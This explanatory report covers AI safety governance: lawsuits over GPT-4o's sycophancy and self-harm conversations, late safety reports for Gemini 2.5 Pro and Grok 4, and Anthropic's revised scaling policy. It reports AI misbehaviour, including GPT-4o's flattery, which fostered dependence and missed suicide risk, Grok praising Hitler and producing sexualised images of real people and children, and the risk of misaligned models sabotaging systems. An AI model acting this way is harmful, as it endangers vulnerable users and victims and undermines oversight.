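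The comparison with GPT-4o is more encouraging, though a 39% drop in undesired answers still leaves 61 of every 100. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, and the clinicians who graded the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists also compared the models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

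The version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of cases on the company's automated test of challenging mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the October version.

### The lawsuits over self-harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They say that OpenAI could have detected and stopped his conversations about self-harm, much as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, though this doesn't establish what caused his death. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the HH update, so the version that OpenAI withdrew can't have played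 a part.

Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, Fortune (2025) reported. Four of those seven people had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the suits, says that OpenAI rushed the model to market while "bypassing meaningful safety testing".

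The public evidence supports only part of this. OpenAI did rush the tests of May 2024, but as far as anyone has reported, those tests were about catastrophic risks. The best-documented case of OpenAI overriding a warning about the model's manner comes from April 2025, almost a year after the launch. To prove the allegation about the launch, the families would probably need internal documents showing who warned of what in 2024.

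Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The families argue that ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety in its design. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so these rules would not apply. If the court agrees, the families could still argue negligence, but hurried testing would then matter more because they would have to show that OpenAI was careless.

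In February 2026 a court order brought twelve of the cases together in San Francisco (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). At the start of December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

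The rulings so far have been procedural and have not addressed whether OpenAI was at fault. The February 2026 order established that the cases raise common questions. In a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, a judge ruled that a similar case in state court was not a reason to put the claims on hold, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

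State governments have also sued OpenAI, with a different argument from the families'. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that OpenAI did too little testing and used flattery to make people dependent. The main charge may be easier to prove than the families' claims, since a state can try to show that a safety claim was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

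The lawsuits no longer concern only GPT-4o. One of the newer plaintiffs is a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026. According to the complaint, the boy began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, weeks after OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

### Withdrawal, return and retirement

Many users tried to keep GPT-4o, even as some families were suing over it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested on Reddit and X. They found the new model colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and he soon promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

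If OpenAI thought GPT-4o was too risky for some people, limiting it to subscribers was a strange solution. The restriction reduced the number of users, but a subscription doesn't show that someone can use the model safely, and the most attached users were probably among the most willing to pay. However, OpenAI hadn't presented the August change mainly as a safety measure. It had promoted GPT-5 as a better model that would spare people a confusing menu, and customers were entitled to disagree.

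In September the company tried a compromise. When a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT could pass that message to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement, reposted by Willison, after "strong reactions" from users. ChatGPT would say which model was answering if the user asked. The compromise used the safer model where it was most needed and left GPT-4o available for other messages, but people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant wanted it for the emotional conversations.

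By mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could now choose a personality such as "friendly", and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley told staff that month that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal gave staff a new reason to favour a chatbot that people return to often, though it didn't break the promises made in May.

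OpenAI retired GPT-4o a few months later. Developers who had built the ChatGPT version into their own software got roughly three months' notice that they would lose access on 16 February 2026, according to a report collected in Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. ChatGPT users got about two weeks. OpenAI announced on 29 January that it would remove the model on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was probably several hundred thousand people. Developers do need time to rewrite software, but two weeks doesn't seem like plenty of notice for someone who talks to the model every day.

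OpenAI's staff had argued about such users long before GPT-4o. In 2020 they debated whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI friends, use the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was risky for vulnerable people, while others said adults should be free to do what they wanted. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

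There are serious reasons to let adults choose which model they use. By OpenAI's estimates, more than 99% of weekly users show none of the signs in the table, and losing a source of comfort can hurt someone. But the April trial showed that people can prefer a version that is worse for them, and someone losing touch with reality is poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot is making that worse. Relatives also bear some of the harm but have no say in which model a person picks. After the flattery episode, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves, but a survey of the general public could easily miss the few people most attached to a model or most at risk from it.

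A company probably doesn't owe anyone a product forever, especially one it considers dangerous, but it owes users an honest account of the risk while they can still choose, and enough notice to adjust. If it has encouraged people to treat the product as a friend, it should also help those who find it hard to stop. OpenAI could learn a lot by asking former GPT-4o users, six months after the retirement, whether they were glad it was gone. Their answers would directly measure long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised in its first post-mortem to give more weight.

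## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, released before their safety reports

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card three months after launching the model. In 2025 Google and xAI also released leading models before publishing their safety reports. Both companies had promised in Seoul to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Grok 4 (xAI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
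| Release | 25 March 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Reply to complaints | A report is "forthcoming" (2 April); the model is "experimental" (3 April) | No answer to the press; an adviser says xAI ran tests |
| First safety report | 16 April, day 22 | Dated 20 August, day 42 |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | 28 April, day 34 | In the same report |
| Names of outside testers | 29 August, day 157 | Not in the report |

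### The "experimental" Gemini

Google's launch announcement for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention safety, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out that week. When reporters asked about the missing safety report, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrast this with Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on all major releases.

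Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, then gave a reason for the delay. According to TIME, she said Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes a model card when the improved version goes into production. This policy makes some sense, because an experimental model may last only a few weeks, and a report on it could mislead people about the version that replaces it.

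But the release wasn't limited. A few days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get it into more hands "asap". The model also doesn't seem to have changed much before the model card came out, since the performance scores in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) come from the experimental version of 25 March. Google published that version's maths and coding scores, so it could probably have published its safety results too.

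Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained few test results. It listed the kinds of tests Google had run, including those under its safety framework, and said that an internal council had reviewed the evidence and decided on the release. It gave numbers only for routine content tests, as changes from an older model. Violations of Google's text policies, for example, fell by 3.6 percentage points. The card didn't give the older model's rate, so a reader can't tell whether violations fell from 4% to almost nothing or from 40% to about 36%. Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too much and sounded "preachy". The card had no results on biological weapons or hacking, and did not mention outside testers.

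Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished testing, or might have finished and be holding back the results until a wider release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Twelve days after the first card, Google published a 17-page update with specific test results and concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. The update doesn't show which explanation was right, because Google could have completed some of the tests in April.

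In August about 60 UK parliamentarians signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for its reports, and disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

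The letter's complaint about lateness is weaker than it sounds, because the Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before deploying it but sets no date for publishing the assessment. Even PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of that clause. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because signatories had agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, and Google had avoided direct questions about this since April.

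When the letter came out, Google told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and two other companies had tested the model, but that the institute had received it only after the March release. The Seoul text asks for outside testing only "as appropriate", so the timing may not break the promise, but it fits poorly with Google's claim that such checks are part of its "development process".

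In July a member of parliament had asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to keep their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She also welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether Google had complied.

Google wasn't unusual in publishing late. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later. PauseAI's UK director told TIME that the group had picked Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, adds that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", a label that, like "experimental", the company chooses for itself.

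### Grok 4 and the missing card

On 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4's launch, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the chatbot had been "too eager to please". He and his team then demonstrated Grok 4 for an hour without mentioning the episode, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

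xAI later apologised and blamed the chatbot's standing instructions, one of which told it not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison (2025) passed on a good objection from another developer, Ian Bicking. A small change in instructions doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis, so xAI must have been laxer about safety to begin with.

Grok 4 soon showed two faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" joke and repeated it. It also sometimes looked up what Musk had said when users asked for its opinion on a political question. xAI changed its instructions and published the changes. People often ask a chatbot its name and its opinions, so modest testing might have found both faults.

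Researchers at other labs were scathing. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a safety report "reckless". Futurism reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI said even the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 "at least sometimes requires jailbreak", meaning a trick to get round its safeguards, implying that Grok 4 would answer dangerous questions without one. Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI had also been late with a report that year. But the absence of a safety report was easy to verify, and the only answer came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI. He said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), but gave no results.

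xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August. TIME still wrote on 29 August that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, so the company can't have publicised it much. The card contains more of substance than Google's first one did. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71%, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI described the model's biology skills as its "area of highest concern" and said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. With these measures, it judged the overall risk to be low.

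The card's results are for the versions "now available" in August. The model refused almost every harmful request, but xAI attributes much of that to its filters and standing instructions. It does not say when it introduced them, so readers can't tell how Grok 4 would have answered the same requests in July. The card also omits "MechaHitler" and the searches for Musk's opinions.

xAI published a new safety policy at about the same time, and broke it within days by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. A watchdog called AI Lab Watch found the violation by reading xAI's own documents.

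### Whether lateness does harm

Publishing a safety report doesn't change the model, so if Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro properly and found nothing alarming, users were as safe on day 1 as on day 34. An earlier report on Gemini would not have prevented any known incident, and the detailed results were fairly reassuring when they came. The main damage was probably to Google's credibility.

The case against xAI is stronger. For six weeks the public could use Grok 4, a model with expert-level virology skills, while outsiders could not find out what safeguards it had. Microsoft tested the model for its own cloud service and warns customers in *Grok 4* that it found the model "less aligned" than others it offered there. But a small company building a product on Grok can't run a testing programme like Microsoft's, so it depends on xAI's report.

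Developers can also lose sales when their reports are late. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a review of the later Grok 4.5, advised against using the model for regulated work that requires a model card, because it didn't have one yet.

The best argument for requiring a company to publish its safety report on launch day is that the company then has to finish its tests by launch, which matters even if nobody reads the report. A company that can publish later may be tempted to finish the tests later too.

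A safety report published on time can still miss risks. In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described filters against self-harm, weapons and child sexual abuse material. Weeks later, Grok was at the centre of a scandal over sexualised images.

### The image scandal of January 2026

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Many of the victims were women who had posted photos of themselves, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

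On 9 January X restricted image requests to paying subscribers, who could still use them for the abuse. After more protests, X said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

Regulators acted faster than they had over any missing safety report. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened another two days later and soon ordered xAI to stop producing the images. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in early February as part of a wider inquiry. These authorities relied mostly on laws about illegal content and online platforms, which apply whether or not a company has documented its model.

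SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI that February, and the AI business now operates as SpaceXAI. When SpaceX later filed to go public, it disclosed that it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly over Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Lists Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as Regulatory Risk in IPO Filing*. Even so, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published three months after the scandal, mentions that the model can generate images through a tool called Grok Imagine but includes no tests of those images.

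### From promise to legal duty

Three sets of rules now cover much of what Google and xAI had promised voluntarily. All three apply to the developers of the most powerful models, and the first two put their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At release | Publish a report with the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Publish a similar report | Have technical documentation ready and publish a summary of the training data; for the riskiest models, assess and reduce severe risks |
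| Serious incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the state within 72 hours | Tell the EU's AI Office without undue delay; its code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks; large developers must run an anonymous channel | No protections of its own | EU whistleblower law covers breaches since August 2026 |
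| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

None of these rules applied when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out. SB 53 would probably have applied to both releases. The law lets a company use its model card as the required report, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, but the company must publish the card by the time it deploys the model.

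Google's argument that the release was "experimental" would have had a better chance under SB 53 than it had with the parliamentarians, because the law's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A trial with a few thousand volunteers might qualify, but it would be much harder to argue that giving a model to hundreds of millions of free users was mainly an evaluation.

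The EU rules are stricter as written, but much of the reporting is not public. Companies that sign the code of practice send their safety report to the AI Office by launch, or up to 15 working days later if they provide an interim version. Critics quoted in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* complained that risky models could reach the market without enough checks, and that the public would see only summaries. Models released before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

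Anyone can compare the date of a report with the date of a launch, so a company that publishes late is almost certain to be caught. Whether the law deters it then depends on the size of the fine and the authorities' willingness to impose it. A week's head start on a rival could easily be worth more than $1 million to a frontier lab, while the EU's maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be around $12 billion.

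SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks has already led to a dispute over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do.

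xAI updated its own framework to comply with SB 53 two days before the law took effect. At about the same time, it sued to block a different California law, which requires AI companies to summarise their training data. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. If the courts accept the free-speech argument, companies could try it against safety reports too. States are meanwhile going further than disclosure. In 2026 Illinois became the first to require yearly independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

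### The releases of 2026

Google published its safety reports more promptly after the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. In May 2025 it said in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time to test Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode. Willison noted that Gemini 3 Pro came with a model card on its release day that November. Gemini 3.1 Pro did too, in February 2026. These releases suggest that the public criticism worked, since Google changed its practice before any law required it to.

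xAI has been less consistent. The card for Grok 4.1 was dated the day of the model's release, but Grok 4.20 was already in the company's consumer apps when its card appeared in April 2026. SpaceXAI then released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and dated its card 14 July. Six days is a big improvement on six weeks, but SB 53 was now in force and allows no delay. The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken the law.

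SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) contains some results that buyers would have wanted during those six days. With its safeguards off, the model reproduced 80% of the known software flaws in a hacking test, compared with 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI said the deployed version refuses most clearly harmful requests of this kind. It also wrote that the card's main purpose was to show where the model is "most useful", which is closer to marketing than to safety reporting.

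SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and five days later the company corrected the card's results on hacking, self-harm and honesty. Anyone who had used the original card to decide whether Grok 4.6 was safe for vulnerable users would have relied on the wrong numbers.

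## Anthropic's promise to pause and its replacement in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The promise, one of the strongest an AI company had made, had been part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Under version 3.0 of the policy, any duty to delay depends on what other companies are doing.

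### The promise of 2023

The first policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and required better defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, and planned to fill in the details once it knew more about such models.

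The first version of Anthropic's policy, like the frameworks other labs published later, required a model that reached a threshold to have matching safeguards. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to pause until the safeguards caught up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, summed up the first as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

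The promise covered training, which made it much stronger than a promise about releases alone. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and staff can misuse it. A pause in training also sets a lab back more than a late launch, since a lab that delays only the launch can keep improving the model while it waits.

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the promise would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and encourage other labs to copy the policy. It also hoped that each threshold would produce evidence that could persuade governments to act. The first two hopes largely came true. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed better classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for weapons content, and activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted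 frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of the original policy.

### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic always described the policy as a living document. The table is based on the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise not to train or deploy without safeguards; makes the tests more flexible; full testing every six months instead of three; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
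| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for helping states build weapons; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; delay now depends on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold, and that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
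| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, a say over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again; fewer staff see the full risk reports |

Some early changes were sensible fixes. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It concluded that the three-month schedule encouraged rushed testing, and doubled the interval to six months.

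The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied it. It had a decent argument that the main danger was many users gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through users bypassing the safeguards than through an employee stealing the model. But a company will always face some suspicion when it decides a requirement is unnecessary just as the requirement comes due.

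Version 3.0 raised the same suspicion on a larger scale. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the old policy with version 3.0 two weeks later.

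### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the safeguards the company expects to implement whatever its rivals do and, separately, those it thinks every frontier lab should adopt. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally". The table below summarizes both lists as they stand in version 3.4.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all labs |
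| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes a catastrophe by individuals or small teams much more likely |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend those protections to more kinds of use; advise policymakers | Make that argument for well-funded attackers too, probably with very high security |
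| Sabotage important systems if it is misaligned | Describe its abilities, tendencies and monitoring in risk reports | Make a strong argument that it won't commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research on better security, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

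The two lists differ most in the last row. Anthropic recommends that a lab with such a model be able to keep out the strongest attackers who are not themselves bound by safety rules. It thinks this would take roughly "SL4", the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to fund "moonshot" projects that look for ways to reach unprecedented security, and it would fulfil that plan even if none of them worked.

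The security projects belong to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable", and says they are not hard commitments. It promises to grade its own progress, and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had launched the security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a harder goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways round its weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic checked this by comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. That is a real result, much harder to achieve than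 launching a project, and outsiders could easily understand what would have counted as failure.

The other main addition is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It assesses the risk from all the company's released models, and from internal ones that could be significantly more dangerous. Unlike a system card, it covers the company's models and safeguards together. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and say where its practice has differed from what it described in the previous report.

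The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with something dangerous largely because rivals impose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. This requirement may be the most useful safeguard in the new policy, because it makes executives put the tempting argument about rivals in writing and defend it to people with less day-to-day responsibility for revenue.

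Anthropic must get a full external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, though since version 3.2 the trust can also demand a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They see nearly everything and can criticise Anthropic in public, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

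### When Anthropic would still delay a model

The promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and they apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic does not list the situations in the last two rows below, but neither would trigger a delay under the appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
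| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one of those rivals can't make the argument | No promise to delay |
| Unclear evidence about rivals | No promise to delay |

If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

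A promise to pause would be hardest to keep in a race between several labs, one of them careless, and Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to plan for. Even a race among careful labs might not trigger a delay, because labs keep their security arrangements secret and Anthropic might never get strong evidence about all of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

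A model that could help design a new germ but couldn't automate AI research would not trigger a delay under the appendix. Anthropic would still have to protect it at the ASL-3 level or better.

So a lot depends on where the AI research threshold lies, and Anthropic has moved it twice since February. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic chose the pace of progress. That is harder to reach, because twice as much research doesn't usually produce twice as much progress.

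Under version 3.4, there are two ways to cross the threshold. The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could run at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined 9-fold gain. A year at double the rate would have to bring as much progress as two normal years, an 81-fold gain.

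The July revision also settled how the threshold applies when AI keeps up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Suppose progress would have dropped to 3-fold a year without AI's help, but AI research tools keep it at the usual 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since a 9-fold gain is two 3-fold gains in a row, but the model has not crossed the threshold, because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace is not. That reasoning is consistent, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the research before any promise to delay applied.

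In May Anthropic also redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It previously covered models that could significantly help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now damage on the scale of COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists through the whole process. Because the new threshold requires less damage but more ability, it is not clearly weaker or stronger overall.

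OpenAI's 2025 competitor clause lets it relax its duty to have safeguards, within limits, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful. OpenAI's policy is therefore stricter when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because its duty stays in place while Anthropic's never begins. Anthropic's policy is stricter about approval, since its board and trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on rivals' behaviour.

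### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful lab stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of AI development, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

This argument depends on how much a pause would raise the risk from rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a rival's has a 5% chance, and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. If Anthropic pauses and the rival's risk stays the same, the chance falls to 5%. The pause makes a catastrophe more likely only if it raises the rival's risk by more than 1.9 percentage points, for example because the rival can no longer copy Anthropic's safety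 research, or because customers move to the more dangerous product.

Staying in the race could let Anthropic influence other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he thinks this works better when Anthropic is in the lead. But the benefit of staying in the race is hard to measure, and a company whose income depends on staying in it isn't the best judge. The argument is weakest for the danger of a misaligned model inside the company. If a lab has reason to think its own model might sabotage its systems, the carelessness of its rivals doesn't make the model any safer to keep running.

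The length of a pause also matters, because Anthropic might lose its place at the frontier if it paused for a year but probably would not if it paused for a few weeks. In November 2026 it put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose by about 7% at the next market opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Version 3 did not require this delay. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current after updating its policy page on 2 December. The company can evidently withstand a short delay, but it has chosen not to commit itself to one.

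Anthropic's second reason is that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its main example is biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial with real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that better models are released before the trials finish.

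This is a good reason to replace fixed lists of tests and controls with broader arguments about safety, as version 3 does, but a poor reason to make delay depend on competitors. When Anthropic was unsure under the old policy, it added the safeguards as a precaution. Under the new policy, it must judge the abilities and protections of other companies' unreleased models as well as its own, which is even more ambiguous, and it has no duty to delay if it is unsure.

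The third reason is that governments did not step in. Anthropic says that US politics has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety has yet to make meaningful progress at the federal level. California, New York and the European Union passed rules that Anthropic counts among the successes of its policy, but these mostly require labs to publish frameworks and reports. Some of the higher safeguards may also be beyond any single company. RAND considers its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from the national security community. A company that promised to pause until it reached such a level could have to pause indefinitely.

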